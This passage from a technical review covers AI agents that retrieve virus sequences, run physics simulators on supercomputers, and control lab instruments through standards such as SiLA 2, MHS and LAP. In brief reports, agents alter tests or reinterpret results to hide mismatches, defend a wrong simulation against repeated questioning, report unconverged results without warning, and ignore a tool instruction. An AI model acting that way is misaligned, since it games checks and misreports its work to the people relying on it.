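The number 3052462 identifies Ebola virus in NCBI's taxonomy. The program first chooses an interface based on the virus. For SARS-CoV-2 and influenza A, it uses packages that NCBI has prepared in advance, which avoids thousands of page requests. For Ebola, it uses the ordinary API and requests only the metadata, filtering by host and place because the server can apply those filters. It fetches the pages in turn and retries any request that fails, changing the batch size if necessary. If the server can't apply a filter, the program removes it from the request and applies it later on the user's computer.

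Next, gget virus applies the remaining metadata filters, such as collection dates and minimum length, on the user's computer. It then downloads sequences only for the records that pass, using their accession numbers (the records' identifiers), and discards any sequence with more than 1,900 ambiguous characters. Protein information is in the full GenBank records, so for a query about proteins, the program also fetches those records, in batches of 200 by default, and filters them before downloading any sequences. To match a place, it searches the location, the region and the virus's name, which is how it finds the Korean influenza records.

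The program saves the sequences and metadata along with a log. The log contains the exact command, the number of records left after each stage and the web address of any failed request, according to the manual, *gget virus*, from scverse, the open-source project that now maintains gget. If a download is interrupted, the user can start a new run that skips the records already retrieved.

To test the tool, Nasri and colleagues added a sentence to each prompt telling the agent to use it, and supplied a manual adapted for agents:

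| Agent | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with gget virus |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 92.8% |
| Biomni | 22.5% | 90.0% |
| Edison Analysis | 40.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 67.1% | 98.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 83.2% | 98.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.3% | 99.7% |

The gap between the best and worst agents shrank from 74 percentage points to 10, and Claude Sonnet 4 with the tool was slightly more accurate than GPT-5.5 without it. Most agents also finished faster. The remaining errors mostly came from how the agents used the tool. Some filtered a correct result again and introduced an error, and others read only part of a large file. In 25 runs, GPT-5.2-pro used another interface despite the instruction.

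### The argument for deterministic retrieval

The argument starts from the claim that retrieval errors are serious and hard to notice. The Ebola example supports this claim. However, VirBench counts even one missing sequence out of 3,000 as a failure, though it will rarely change the estimated date of an outbreak. For a diagnostic test, the missing sequence might be the one variant that the test can't detect. How complete the data must be depends on their use, but the agent and its user need to know when something is missing.

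The argument also assumes that a fixed program retrieves data more accurately than an agent that works out its own method. Being deterministic is not enough, since a tool that always returned the first 1,000 records would be deterministic but wrong. Nasri and colleagues therefore use a stricter definition, which also requires the result to contain every matching record and no others. They tested fixed code without a language model by running all 120 queries every hour for a day. gget virus succeeded every time. Simple scripts built on NCBI's two main interfaces succeeded in about 88% and 90% of runs, judging by the sample sizes in the preprint's statistics. These rates are roughly the same as GPT-5.5's on its own, so much of gget virus's advantage over the best agent seems to come from its retries and fallbacks.

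Newer models may not need such a tool. The best and worst models in VirBench were released only about a year apart, and later models probably do better still. Luebbert accepts that the benefit of tools like gget virus could soon approach zero. In one of three attempts at a query, GPT-5.5 found gget virus by itself, and only that attempt succeeded. But small error rates add up. If a project needs ten datasets and the errors are independent, GPT-5.5 would get all ten right about 40% of the time without the tool and 97% of the time with it. Even a model that made no errors would have to spend time rediscovering NCBI's quirks for each task, and anyone checking its work would have to read a new script each time. An agent could avoid this by writing a script once, testing it and saving it, but that script would itself be a deterministic tool, so better models weaken the case for having people write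 these tools more than the case for using them.

The same people made gget virus and VirBench, which probably exaggerates the tool's advantage. VirBench's correct answers come from the web page that gget virus imitates, and its queries use filters that gget virus offers as options. The team also revised the tool's manual several times to make it easier for agents to use. Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models were tested, contributed computing credits. The team has not published the full set of queries, to keep the answers out of models' training data, but researchers can ask for access. A test by another group, with its own queries, would give a fairer estimate of the tool's advantage.

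gget has also had the kind of fault that a shared tool passes on to all its users. scverse's *What's new* records that the developers withdrew a release in May 2024 partly because its code for DNA inversions reversed the sequence without switching to the complementary strand. The output was a valid-looking but wrong sequence. In 2026, after the Open Targets database retired a field, gget's query for gene expression began to return an empty table, which an agent could take to mean that the gene isn't active in any tissue. scverse's *Active users of this documentation website* lists Biomni, another agent system called PantheonOS and an MCP server among the software that builds on gget.

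However, scverse automatically tests gget's modules twice a week. Even if each agent found its own method, their errors might not be independent, because GPT-5.5 tended to repeat its own mistakes. For an important dataset, a person can run the query by hand on the database's web page and compare the results.

### Tests on other databases

Other groups have also found that agents struggle with scientific databases. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) includes 86 questions that require data from 43 biological sources. The team chose most of the sources by analysing where the data in 1,000 recent biology preprints came from or was deposited. These questions were among the hardest in the benchmark, even for models with web search and code tools. On tasks with DNA sequences, models did much better when the sequence was in the prompt or a file than when they had to retrieve it. The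 two studies have different authors and questions, but the teams are connected. Most of Laurent's co-authors work at Edison Scientific, the company behind Edison Analysis, and both teams include people from the research organisation FutureHouse.

LABBench2 doesn't test whether a dedicated retrieval tool would help. ToolUniverse's gains on database questions suggest that it would, but its developers ran that test themselves. The paper-search agent described in *AstaBench* (2025) divides the work much as an agent with gget virus does. For complex requests about details such as a paper's year and venue, a language model writes a structured plan, and a hand-written program turns it into API calls.

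An agent can write an incorrect query even when the interface is complete. Some astronomical databases accept queries in SQL, a standard database language that can express almost any filter. *Querying an astronomical database using large language models* (2026) cites an older benchmark in which models translated questions into SQL for several databases. For the Sloan Digital Sky Survey, a large catalogue of stars and galaxies, the best model translated only 33% of the questions correctly. Current models probably do much better, but they still have to work out which table and column contain the quantity the user wants.

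Agents can also draw wrong conclusions from correct data. LatchBio's *Benchmarking AI Agents on Pathogen Genomic Surveillance* describes 100 tasks in which agents had to analyse sequencing data. The 16 combinations of model and agent software passed between about 14% and 50% of the tasks. The agents usually found reasonable programs but chose the wrong reference sequence or threshold, or misread the result. A retrieval tool would not correct these errors of judgement.

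### What a good data tool returns

A data tool should return enough information for an agent to tell a complete result from a partial one, and for another person to obtain the same records later. If the Ebola download lost its connection near the end, for example, the tool could return this:

```json
{
  "status": "incomplete",
  "records_matched": 266,
  "records_returned": 246,
  "data_version": "NCBI Virus, retrieved 2026-06-12 09:30 UTC",
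  "accessions_file": "accessions.txt",
  "errors": [
    {"batch": 4, "records": 20, "reason": "read timeout"}
  ]
}
```

An example log in gget virus's manual starts with 2,150 Ebola records and ends with 2,130. The program failed to fetch details for the missing 20, but the log lists them under "records excluded" by filtering. An agent could easily mistake this for a normal result, even though the log also contains a warning. The tool should list failed downloads separately from records that a filter removed.

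The data version identifies the state of the database at the time of the query. Some databases publish dated releases. In an example from scverse (2026), a query for the "stable" version of CELLxGENE, a collection of single-cell data, retrieves the release of 8 November 2025. The tool should return this date, because "stable" may later refer to another release. If a database changes continuously, the tool can record the time of retrieval, and the user can exclude records released after a chosen date. This cutoff doesn't undo later corrections to older records, so a project that must be repeatable should also keep a snapshot, a saved copy of the data.

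Another person can use the accession numbers, including their version digits, to fetch the same records. An agent can also use them to compare two results record by record, which would reveal a dataset that has the correct number of records but includes the wrong ones.

Finally, a tool should report a failure explicitly. In another log from the manual, NCBI's server broke down during a search for viral sequences from people in Gabon. The log lists the status as failed but the number of sequences as zero, so an agent that read only the number would report that none exist. An MCP server should return a tool execution error without a count in this case, and should report zero only when the search has finished and found nothing.

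## Running simulators through agents

A simulator is a program that uses equations to calculate how a physical system behaves. Most tests of agents with simulators have involved quantum chemistry (which derives the properties of molecules and materials from their electrons), molecular dynamics (which moves atoms forward in tiny time steps) or fluid dynamics. Unlike a database query, a simulation may wait in a queue and run for hours before anyone notices a wrong setting, and the mistake may go unnoticed even then.

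### Why simulators are harder to call than databases

Large simulations use a lot of computing time and run on shared supercomputers, where a scheduler program holds each job until enough processors are free. *LatticeMind* (Vegh, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the supercomputing centre NERSC supplied 57 million compute hours in 2023, and that about a fifth went to one package for density functional theory (DFT), a widely used quantum-chemistry method. It also cites a study of eight large systems in which failed jobs often used more resources than successful ones.

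A user can choose the filters of a database query mostly independently, but the settings of a simulation interact. Dawson, Beal and colleagues (2026) point out in *LARA-HPC* that in a DFT calculation, the approximation for the forces between electrons, the simplified description of each atom's core, the spin and the numerical accuracy must all be compatible. Many studies also chain several calculations, each needing a file from the previous one. Such chains often fail even without a language model. In MC3D, a large database of inorganic crystals, 67.4% of the workflows completed on the first try and 14.5% failed despite automatic error handling.

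### From submission to result

To run a job, the agent writes the input files and a script that requests a number of nodes (the separate computers that make up a supercomputer) for a set time. The scheduler returns a job number. The agent then polls, checking at intervals whether the job is waiting, running, complete or failed, and fetches the output when the job ends. Polling once a minute during a twelve-hour job would add 720 calls to the model's context, so it is better to have an ordinary program poll and alert the model when the status changes.

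In *Experiences with Model Context Protocol Servers for Science and High Performance Computing* (2025), Pan, Chard and colleagues describe MCP servers they built on top of existing research services. One server reports the queues and maintenance schedules at NERSC and Argonne National Laboratory, and another runs Python functions on remote computers and retrieves the results. Using these servers, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4 found the lowest-energy arrangements of 49 copper structures on an Argonne cluster. Agents could often correct a malformed call or a wrong file path after reading the error message, but they also repeated mistakes within a session and sometimes left tasks incomplete. Pan and colleagues give no success rates and list recovery in long-running tasks as an open problem.

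A job can reach its time limit before the calculation is complete. The sample script that Dawson and colleagues wrote for Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer, has a limit of two hours, so a twelve-hour calculation would need at least six such jobs. Simulators regularly save a checkpoint, a file that contains the current state of the calculation, such as the position and velocity of every atom, and the next job restarts from that file. If the agent picks an old checkpoint, it repeats work, and if it changes the temperature by accident, the result mixes simulations run at different temperatures.

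The agent itself can also stop or lose track of a running job. *Empowering Scientific Workflows with Federated Agents* (Kamatar, Pauloski and colleagues, 2025) presents Academy, a framework that stores messages in a mailbox while an agent or a facility is offline. Academy lets agents save their state to disk, but the developer decides what to save and how often. For a simulation, the saved state should include the job number, the machine, the exact input files, the latest checkpoint, the fixes already tried and the computing time used.

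Some of the information an agent uses to run a simulator goes out of date. In *Can Autonomous LLM Agents Execute Multireference Quantum Chemistry Calculations?*, Lee and Rondinelli (2026) had an agent select orbitals (the regions that electrons occupy in a molecule) by number. The numbering can change from one calculation to the next, so they instructed the agent to recheck it before each decision. The agent also reread a file that recorded the state of its task, because new text gradually displaces older instructions from the model's context.

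### Finished, converged and valid

A simulation has finished when the program has ended normally and written its output. It has numerically converged when more iterations, a finer grid or a longer run would change the answer by less than a chosen tolerance. It is valid for the scientific question when its equations and settings describe the intended system accurately enough to answer that question.

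A program can stop at its maximum number of iterations before the answer settles. Even if the answer settles, the grid may be too coarse, so convergence must also be tested on a finer grid. A calculation can also converge to the wrong answer. In Lee and Rondinelli's calculations, the program sometimes replaced an important orbital with an unintended one and then converged smoothly to the wrong electronic state. *EasyFoam* (2026), which describes an agent for the fluid-dynamics package OpenFOAM, therefore gives separate scores for execution, numerical quality and the physical quantity of interest.

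In *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations*, Park, Chung and colleagues (2026) give an example of a single setting that spoils a result. They asked an agent to measure how far lithium ions move in a battery's liquid electrolyte, using the molecular-dynamics package LAMMPS. The usual measure is the mean squared displacement (MSD), the average squared distance the ions have moved. Over long times, the MSD grows in proportion to time t, and the diffusivity is D = MSD/(6t).

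The agent had instructions to remove any drift of the whole liquid. The `com` option in LAMMPS appears to do this, but it subtracts the average movement of only the selected atoms, which here were the lithium ions. Suppose that two ions move 3 Å and 1 Å in the same direction while the liquid as a whole stays still. The correct mean squared displacement (MSD) is (9 + 1)/2 = 5 Å². With `com`, LAMMPS subtracts the ions' average movement of 2 Å, which leaves 1 Å and −1 Å and gives an MSD of 1 Å². If N ions move independently, the option lowers the MSD by a fraction of about 1/N, or 5% for 20 ions, and by more if they tend to move together.

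This simulation finishes without an error message. It can also pass a convergence test, because the mean squared displacement of independent ions still grows linearly, but with a lower slope. The resulting diffusivity is wrong but plausible. An agent based on GPT-5-mini made this mistake in 99 of 100 scripts. When a stronger model marked the relevant passages in the LAMMPS manual, 66% of the scripts were correct.

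Park and colleagues call an error silent if it distorts the result without a warning, loud if it crashes the program or gives an obviously absurd result, and benign if it doesn't seriously affect the result. The size of a mistake can determine which kind it is. If a user asks for a time step of 2 femtoseconds, a step of 1 femtosecond only makes the simulation slower, 3 distorts the physics without a warning, and 10 crashes the program.

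### How often agents succeed

Several groups have compared a fairly simple agent with one that has more structure around the same model. In *El Agente Quntur*, Pérez-Sánchez, Zou and colleagues (2026) compared Claude Code, a general coding agent given basic support for the quantum-chemistry package ORCA, with a team of 58 specialised agents that runs the same package. The team succeeds El Agente Q, which handled a narrower range of calculations. For their more structured agents, Lee and Rondinelli added a list of remedies for each kind of failure, Vegh and colleagues added checks before the simulator starts, and Park and colleagues split the work among several agents and had other models review it.

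| Study | Tasks | Model | Simpler agent | More structured agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pérez-Sánchez and colleagues | 17 quantum-chemistry exercises, five runs each | Claude Opus 4.5 | 61.7 points out of 100 | 90.5 points out of 100 |
| Lee and Rondinelli | 558 energies of excited molecules | Claude Opus 5 | 24.9% obtained | 44.1% obtained |
| Vegh and colleagues | 23 DFT cases, three runs each | GPT-5.4-mini | 71.0% correct | 100% correct |
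| Park and colleagues | Lithium diffusivity, 30 runs | GPT-5 | 57% without serious errors | 87% without serious errors |

The rows are not comparable with each other, and each group tested its own system. Structure doesn't always increase token use, since El Agente Quntur used about a quarter as many tokens as Claude Code. Lee and Rondinelli's results suggest that choosing the settings is harder than running the program. When they gave the agent the complete published settings, its energies differed from the published energies by 0.023 eV on average, compared with errors of 0.339 eV when it chose settings with the help of the list.

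Few studies report how many errors were silent, meaning that they gave no warning. In Park and colleagues' 30 runs with several agents, all four serious errors were silent, as were 12 of the 13 with a single agent. These are small samples from one type of calculation, but they suggest that a user who sees no error message has learned little about whether the answer is right. Harder tasks can produce a larger share of loud errors, which do give a warning. Experts examined five scripts that GPT-5.4 wrote for depositing copper on a surface and found two loud errors and no silent ones.

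Errors that the simulator reports are also easier to repair. *A Preliminary Assessment of Coding Agents for CFD Workflows* (2026) found that agents could fix missing files and syntax mistakes in OpenFOAM using its detailed error messages. Choosing the right physics is harder. According to *PhyNiKCE* (2026), the accuracy of earlier fluid-dynamics agents fell to about 30% on complex cases from the research literature.

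Asking an agent to check its own work does not reliably find silent errors. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) examined 249 trials in which agents submitted code that failed an independent test. The code was for finite-element analysis, a method for calculating stresses and other fields in solid objects. In 28.5% of these trials, the agent had compared its code with a reference calculation that contained the same error or untested assumption. In another 12.0%, it changed the test or reinterpreted the result to explain away a mismatch.

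In *False Summit and Silent Drift* (2026), an agent simulated a film growing on a surface and left out the factor that slows growth as the surface fills up. A person questioned the result three times, and the agent defended it each time with increasingly elaborate arguments. An independent check, such as comparing the simulation with a known solution for a simple case, is more useful than further explanation from the agent.

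### Generated code or fixed workflows

One way to limit such errors is to let the agent call only fixed workflows, sequences of steps that a person has written and tested. For example, Dawson and colleagues describe an MCP tool that calculates the energy of a water molecule on the Fugaku supercomputer. The agent can choose the grid spacing and the numbers of nodes, processes and threads, but it can't write its own commands for the machine. Experts can inspect the procedure once, and every run then follows the same steps.

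Workflow managers handle longer procedures. In *The (R)evolution of Scientific Workflows in the Agentic AI Era*, Shin, Souza and colleagues (2025) credit them with tracking which step depends on which, handling failures and allocating computers. AiiDA, described in a 2020 paper cited by *From Experiments to Expertise* (2026), combines automated workflows with a record of the data and calculations behind each result. An agent that calls such a manager doesn't have to keep all of this in its context. But most workflow managers need every step specified before the work starts, so they can't easily change course after an unexpected result.

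Dawson and colleagues illustrate this limitation with the atomisation energy, the energy needed to separate a molecule into its atoms. Computing it requires matching calculations for the molecule and each atom. A scientist may then want to compare descriptions of the atomic cores or repeat the calculations on finer grids. With fixed tools, somebody has to provide for each variation in advance.

An agent that writes its own code can add functions as needed. Pan and colleagues' agent wrote functions to calculate the electronic energy gaps of six battery solvents, and the results were consistent with published values. But generated code varies between runs. *Demonstration of a Structured Agentic Workflow for Applied Quantum Computing Research* (2026) describes five attempts by Claude Sonnet 5 at the same quantum-chemistry problem. Each attempt used a different arrangement of the atoms, and three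 did not follow an explicit instruction about which electrons to include.

A fixed workflow is better for a calculation that a laboratory repeats often, provided each new case falls within the range someone has tested. Generated code suits new questions, where a person is more likely to examine the result closely. LARA-HPC, Dawson and colleagues' system, combines the two. The model writes the scientific procedure, and fixed software checks it and submits it to the supercomputer.

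### Input checks and computing budgets

Many mistakes are visible in the input files before the simulator starts. In LatticeMind, the agent first lists the stages, the files each one needs and the order they must run in. Fixed code then checks that every setting exists and has the right type, and that each stage reads the correct file from an earlier one. If a check fails, the agent gets the error and can repair the files up to three times before the program stops. A check that a proposed command must pass before it reaches a simulator or device is called a validation gate.

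When Vegh and colleagues removed the gate and the repairs that depend on it, the success rate fell from 100% to 58%. An agent that repaired its files only after a failed run reached 71% and used about twice as many tokens per correct result. These figures probably overstate how well the method works, because the researchers adapted their test cases from the simulator's tutorials and documentation, which were also sources for the rules in the checks. Four of the six authors work for Nanoacademic Technologies, which sells the simulator.

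A dry run goes further by having the simulator read the input and set up the calculation without running it. In one of Dawson and colleagues' examples, the dry run rejected an agent's request for a spin polarisation of 2 for a hydrogen atom, which is impossible with a single electron. A dry run can also estimate memory. For a water molecule on a titanium dioxide surface, the user allowed four processes and 26 GB of memory per node, or 6,656 MB per process. The dry run estimated that each process would need 6,935 MB on eight nodes, which exceeded the limit, and 5,473 MB on ten, so the agent recommended ten.

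Neither kind of check would catch the `com` mistake, because `com` is a legitimate option. Park and colleagues also used several language model calls to review the agents' work and vote on it. Among runs that reached the last stage, this reduced the share that gave a wrong but plausible diffusivity from 17.8% to 7.5%.

A computing budget limits how much computing an agent can use on a task, measured for instance in node-hours (the number of nodes multiplied by the hours they run). A job that runs for up to two hours on ten nodes can use 20 node-hours, and three attempts can use 60. The software that submits jobs should enforce the limit, because a model can miscount or fail to follow an instruction. When it submits a job, the software should also reserve the most node-hours the job could use, then release the unused part afterwards. Otherwise an agent could exceed its budget by submitting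 five jobs before the first one's usage is recorded.

A tight budget can encourage an agent to accept a poor result. In Park and colleagues' test, the instructions called for a longer simulation if the MSD didn't fit a straight line well enough. In four runs that narrowly missed this standard, the agent still reported the diffusivity, once without a warning. The user's request for a "quick" simulation may have influenced the agent. When the budget runs out, the submission software can label the result as unconverged and keep the last checkpoint, so that a person can decide whether to extend the run.

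## Describing a laboratory instrument to a model

A laboratory instrument acts on real samples from the first command, so an agent needs to know beforehand what the device does and what it can damage. Some of this information is in the device's software, but much of it is in paper manuals or known only to the person who usually runs the machine. A capability description collects it in a machine-readable file that lists what the instrument can do, its limits and the units it uses.

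### What an agent needs to know

A benchtop centrifuge, for example, spins tubes of liquid to drive heavier material to the bottom. To use one, an agent needs a list of its functions, such as spinning, braking and opening the lid, and it needs the right units. Many protocols give the speed in revolutions per minute (rpm), but the force on the sample also depends on the tube's distance from the axis. In multiples of gravity (g), the force is 1.118 × 10⁻⁵ × r × N², where r is this distance in centimetres and N is the speed in rpm. At 15,000 rpm, a tube 8 cm from the axis experiences about 20,100 g, and one at 10 cm about 25,200 g.

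noze's *Model Hardware Standard*, a software company's blog post, describes how the automation company Tetsuwan Scientific deals with differences between machines. A scientist can ask for a five-minute spin at 15,000 rpm without naming a centrifuge, and Tetsuwan's software finds a suitable one on the network and converts the value into that machine's parameters. To keep the force the same, the software would need the dimensions of each machine's rotor, the part that holds the tubes.

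The agent also needs to know the permitted range of speeds, which depends on the rotor, and the hazards, such as the violent shaking that unbalanced tubes cause. It should know which effects are reversible, since stopping a spin early won't restore cells that the force has already burst. A calibration record shows when someone last compared the displayed speed with an independent measurement. The technician who uses the centrifuge every day may be the only person who knows that the lid sticks after a long run.

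Instruments also differ in which samples they accept. One may take only thin films, while another also takes powders and solid blocks. Without this information, an agent could send a powder to a machine that can't hold it. According to NIST, the US standards agency, a standard for exchanging sample holders could describe details such as the form, size, number, temperature and atmosphere of samples.

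Even a complete description of the device may not be enough, because the right settings often depend on the sample. When the drug company Genentech had Claude optimise a pipetting robot, the model settled on about 140 microlitres per second for water and 10 for a protein solution, according to noze. Genentech's automation experts considered both values reasonable. A description that contained only the permitted range of flow rates would allow either value for either liquid. Tetsuwan's chief executive, Cristian Ponce, says in Mint's *Anthropic’s new AI system lets lab machines talk to each other* that pipetting robots need specific instructions about viscosity, speed and position.

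### EPICS, SiLA 2 and OPC UA

Laboratories had common interfaces for instruments long before language models could use them. EPICS, the Experimental Physics and Industrial Control System, is the dominant one at particle accelerators and synchrotrons. It represents equipment as process variables, named values that programs can read and change over a network. A motor typically has separate variables for its requested position, its measured position, and the limits of its travel.

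Two Python packages, Ophyd and Bluesky, make these variables easier to use. Ophyd groups the variables that belong to one device into a single object, so that a scientist can refer to the sample motor by one name instead of a dozen. Bluesky carries out a plan, such as moving the motor in steps and taking an image at each one, and records the measurements as a stream of structured events. According to Zhu and colleagues, 26 of the 28 beamlines at NSLS-II, the synchrotron at Brookhaven National Laboratory, use Bluesky and Ophyd, and several other synchrotrons have adopted them.

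SiLA 2, from the Standardisation in Lab Automation initiative, covers ordinary laboratory devices. A developer describes a device as a set of features in a common definition language. For a shaker, a feature might contain a command to shake, with a speed and a duration, and a property for the current temperature. A program can find the shaker on the local network, request a list of its commands and their data types, start a long operation and follow its progress. SiLA 2 dates from 2018, and noze found that developers were still updating its code in August 2026. It has implementations for Python, C#, C++, Rust and Java.

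OPC UA is a general standard for industrial equipment that represents a device as a network of linked data points. Its laboratory extension, the Laboratory and Analytical Device Standard (LADS), defines how this network presents a device's functional units (the parts that can work separately), the programs they can run, their results and their current state. A client that supports LADS can therefore look for results in the same way on a balance and on a chromatograph, which separates mixtures. Zhu and colleagues object that LADS relies on templates and gives a client no way to compose a new procedure while it runs.

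### Can language models use the older standards?

Zhu and colleagues object more broadly that all these standards assume a client whose program specifies in advance exactly which commands to issue. An agent instead starts with a goal and has to find out what the instrument can do, whether an action is safe and how to interpret the result. They have an interest in this argument because they propose the Lab Agent Protocol (LAP) to fill the gap. LAP would run on top of standards like SiLA 2, not replace them.

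The objection is too strong if taken literally. A SiLA 2 client can request a device's list of commands at run time, and a language model can read that list much as it reads a list of MCP tools. SiLA 2's definition language also allows units and ranges for parameters, and one of its standard features locks a device for a single client. At an NSLS-II beamline, an assistant called VISION has already let scientists take measurements through Bluesky by speaking to a language model.

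A narrower version of the objection is more convincing. A programmer who writes a fixed procedure reads the manual first and writes code that allows for facts the interface may leave out, such as that a measurement uses up the sample or that the robot arm can hit an open lid. An agent that chooses commands during the experiment needs these facts while it works. A laboratory can supply them in an extra file and keep its existing drivers, so the objection supports better descriptions more than it supports a new protocol.

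Even with a common device standard, connecting laboratories takes custom work. Laboratories in Toronto, Vancouver, Glasgow, Illinois and Fukuoka together made and tested more than 1,000 candidate materials for organic lasers. The project's software, ChemOS 2.0, controlled devices through the SiLA 2 standard, but Zhu and colleagues report that the team still had to write custom code to link the sites.

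### The Model Hardware Standard

Anthropic previewed the Model Hardware Standard (MHS) on 27 August 2026. To add a device, someone first writes a driver for it, possibly with an agent's help. The driver translates between the device's own commands and two basic ones: "read", which might get a temperature, and "write", which might set it. It also uses a standard format to let agents and other devices find the device on the network.

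Next, the user adds tags, which are plain-language notes on what the code doesn't show. Anthropic gives the example of a robot arm's weight, which matters for moving the arm safely. The user can type the tags or have an agent interview them about the equipment. The driver uses the tags to generate a reference file that covers what the device can measure, what a client can adjust and which safety limits the driver enforces. A model that has never encountered the device can read this file before sending a command.

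The agent then controls the device through MCP, command-line instructions, or code files. Anthropic presents MCP as only one of these routes, although Fortune (2026) describes MHS as built on MCP. Code files can combine commands for several devices and run without the model, which suits long jobs and fast adjustments. The quantum computing company QuEra used this approach to stabilise a laser.

The read and write commands closely resemble EPICS's process variables. According to noze, the new element is a description that people write for a model to read, including physical constraints and safety limits. MHS is therefore meant to give models the knowledge that programmers used to get from manuals.

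Generic read and write commands leave much for a device maker to decide, as an early MHS driver from MBF Bioscience shows. The company makes ScanImage, a program that runs laser-scanning microscopes in hundreds of neuroscience laboratories. Through the driver, an agent can set the area, timing and channels of a scan, then read the images as they arrive, along with where and when the microscope took them. MBF Bioscience deliberately allows only a few settings to change during a scan, and the driver won't operate until someone has properly commissioned ScanImage. When the company described the driver, it was still testing it and had not released it to customers.

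The MHS specification is not public. Anthropic plans to make it open source after the preview, but noze found no specification or official code repository on 29 August, and there was no sign of either by early October. Outsiders can't yet examine the licence, the security model or any test for whether a driver complies, or tell how a limit in ordinary language becomes one that the driver enforces. If a user writes "never heat this block above 60 °C when the lid is open", someone has to turn the sentence into code that checks both the temperature and the lid, or the limit works only if the model obeys it.

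Anthropic claims that MHS cuts the time needed to connect devices from weeks or months to hours or minutes. According to noze's summary of the pilot projects, a team at Carnegie Mellon University spent about eight hours writing drivers for a liquid handler, a plate reader, a robot arm and cameras, and software to coordinate them. A doctoral student at the University of Washington connected six instruments in under a week. At Janelia, adding a camera to a microscope that already used MHS took minutes, compared with several days before.

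These accounts support a setup time of "hours or days" for a new set of instruments and "minutes" for an addition to an existing set. They come from early users whose results Anthropic chose to publish, and none compares MHS with the same model writing ordinary drivers. Some of the time saved may therefore come from Claude's ability to write code, and a laboratory could save that time without a new standard.

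### LAP's InstrumentCard

LAP puts similar information into an InstrumentCard, a file with fixed fields. A program called an Instrument Agent publishes the card at a standard web address and translates requests into the device's own commands. Despite its name, this program does not have to contain a language model. The laboratory signs the card cryptographically, so a client can check where it came from.

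Zhu and colleagues illustrate the card with a powder X-ray diffractometer, which identifies crystals by measuring how strongly they scatter X-rays at different angles. The card gives the maker and model, the location, the date when the calibration expires and the reference material used for it. It then describes the instrument's one capability, a powder scan. Here is a shortened and rearranged version of that entry:

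```json
{
  "id": "powder-scan",
  "inputSchema": {
    "twoThetaStart": {"minimum": 5, "maximum": 120, "unit": "deg"},
    "stepSize": {"minimum": 0.001, "unit": "deg"},
    "timePerStep": {"default": 0.5, "unit": "s"}
  },
  "consumesSample": true,
  "reversible": true,
  "safetyClass": "S1",
  "interlocks": ["doorClosed", "shutter"],
  "estimatedDuration": {"unit": "s", "value": 1200}
}
```

The field `twoThetaStart` is the angle at which the scan begins. The interlocks, here for the door and the X-ray shutter, block unsafe actions whatever command arrives. LAP has four safety classes: S0 for emergency stops; S1 for routine, reversible operations without a hazard; S2 for operations that are costly, hard to reverse or use up an irreplaceable sample; and S3 for hazardous operations.

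The example card marks the scan as reversible but also says that it consumes the sample. Ordinary powder diffraction leaves most samples intact, so the "consumes the sample" entry is probably the mistake. If that entry is correct, though, an agent that relied on the "reversible" entry could lose the only specimen. A format checker would accept both entries because each field contains a valid value.

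The laboratory's signature doesn't prevent such errors either, because it shows who issued the card, not whether its contents are true. Zhu and colleagues recognise that a laboratory might understate a hazard through carelessness or to avoid approval steps. They suggest a minimum safety class for each type of instrument, but this requires an agreed list of instrument types, which doesn't exist yet.

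Some properties are also poorly described by a fixed value. The card lists an estimated duration of 20 minutes and a cost of $8 for a scan, whatever settings the agent chooses. A scan from 10 to 80 degrees in steps of 0.01 degrees has 7,000 steps, which take about 58 minutes at the default half second each. A scan of the full range, from 5 to 120 degrees, at the smallest permitted step would take about 16 hours. An agent planning a day's measurements needs a formula for the duration, or a function that calculates it from the proposed settings.

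### From a free-text goal to a command

An agent can fill in the fields of a scan itself after reading the card. LAP also has an optional method, `intent.resolve`, in which the agent sends a goal in ordinary language and the Instrument Agent replies with a proposed command before anything moves. If the goal is a fine-step powder pattern from 10 to 80 degrees, the Instrument Agent proposes a powder scan with those angles and a step of 0.01 degrees, and lists its interpretation of "fine" as an assumption.

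If the agent accepts, it sends back the proposal's identifier with a confirmation, and the instrument carries out exactly that proposal. To use a different step, the agent can submit its own complete command. A vague goal such as "scan this sample" produces questions about the start angle, the end angle and whether the step should be 0.01 or 0.05 degrees. If the instrument has no suitable function, the agent gets an error with a reason, so it can look for another instrument.

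Every command then passes through a validation gate, whether the settings came from a proposal, the agent or a person. Fixed code compares the settings with the card's ranges and rejects the job if the calibration has expired. A request to start at 2 degrees would fail with an error giving the permitted minimum of 5. The 16-hour scan would pass unless it exceeded a spending limit set by the agent, and at a flat $8 it probably wouldn't. LAP also includes time-limited exclusive rights to an instrument and human approval for risky operations.

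The proposal puts the exact settings in writing before the instrument acts, so a person can inspect them and another laboratory can repeat them. The agent's confirmation is a limited safeguard because the agent is a language model. If the program that interprets the goal also relies on one, both could misread "fine" in the same way. Zhu and colleagues therefore present `intent.resolve` as an aid to reliability and rely on the later checks for safety.

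LAP has not been tested. Zhu and colleagues support it only with arguments and worked examples, and they plan to test it first on a simulated diffractometer running on a laptop. There is no evidence yet on whether `intent.resolve` leads to fewer mistakes than letting the agent fill in the fields from the card.

### How the standards compare

The hub-based Science Context Protocol (SCP) also includes a common layer for device drivers. The entries below for SiLA 2, LADS and SCP draw largely on Zhu and colleagues, whose own design is one of those compared.

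| Standard | How it describes an instrument | Role of ordinary language | How a client connects | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiLA 2 | Typed commands and properties | No support for free-text goals | Directly, over the local network | In use since 2018, with devices from many vendors |
| LADS | Functional units, programs, results and states | No way to express a scientific goal | Through OPC UA | Published |
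| MHS | Read and write commands plus a generated reference file | Users' tags supply the contents of the reference file | Through MCP, the command line or code | Limited preview, specification unpublished |
| LAP | A signed card with units, limits, hazards and calibration | Optional translation of goals into proposed commands | Directly, or through a laboratory coordinator | Untested design |
| SCP | Tool descriptions and a common driver layer | The hub drafts plans from a request | Through the hub | In use on its developers' platform |

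MHS and LAP are both meant to give a model the contents of the manual, LAP through fixed fields and MHS through free-text tags. Fixed fields are easier for ordinary software to check, so a scheduler can find every capability marked as consuming its sample without using a language model. Free text can cover oddities that no one thought to create a field for, such as the centrifuge's sticking lid, but only a model or a person can use it.

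A laboratory could sensibly use both forms, with fields for units, ranges, hazards and calibration, and notes for everything else. It does not need to wait for either standard to mature. If its devices already have SiLA 2 or EPICS drivers, it can write the description now and move it to another format later. Someone who knows the machine should check each entry against how the machine actually behaves.

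### Instruments with only an on-screen interface

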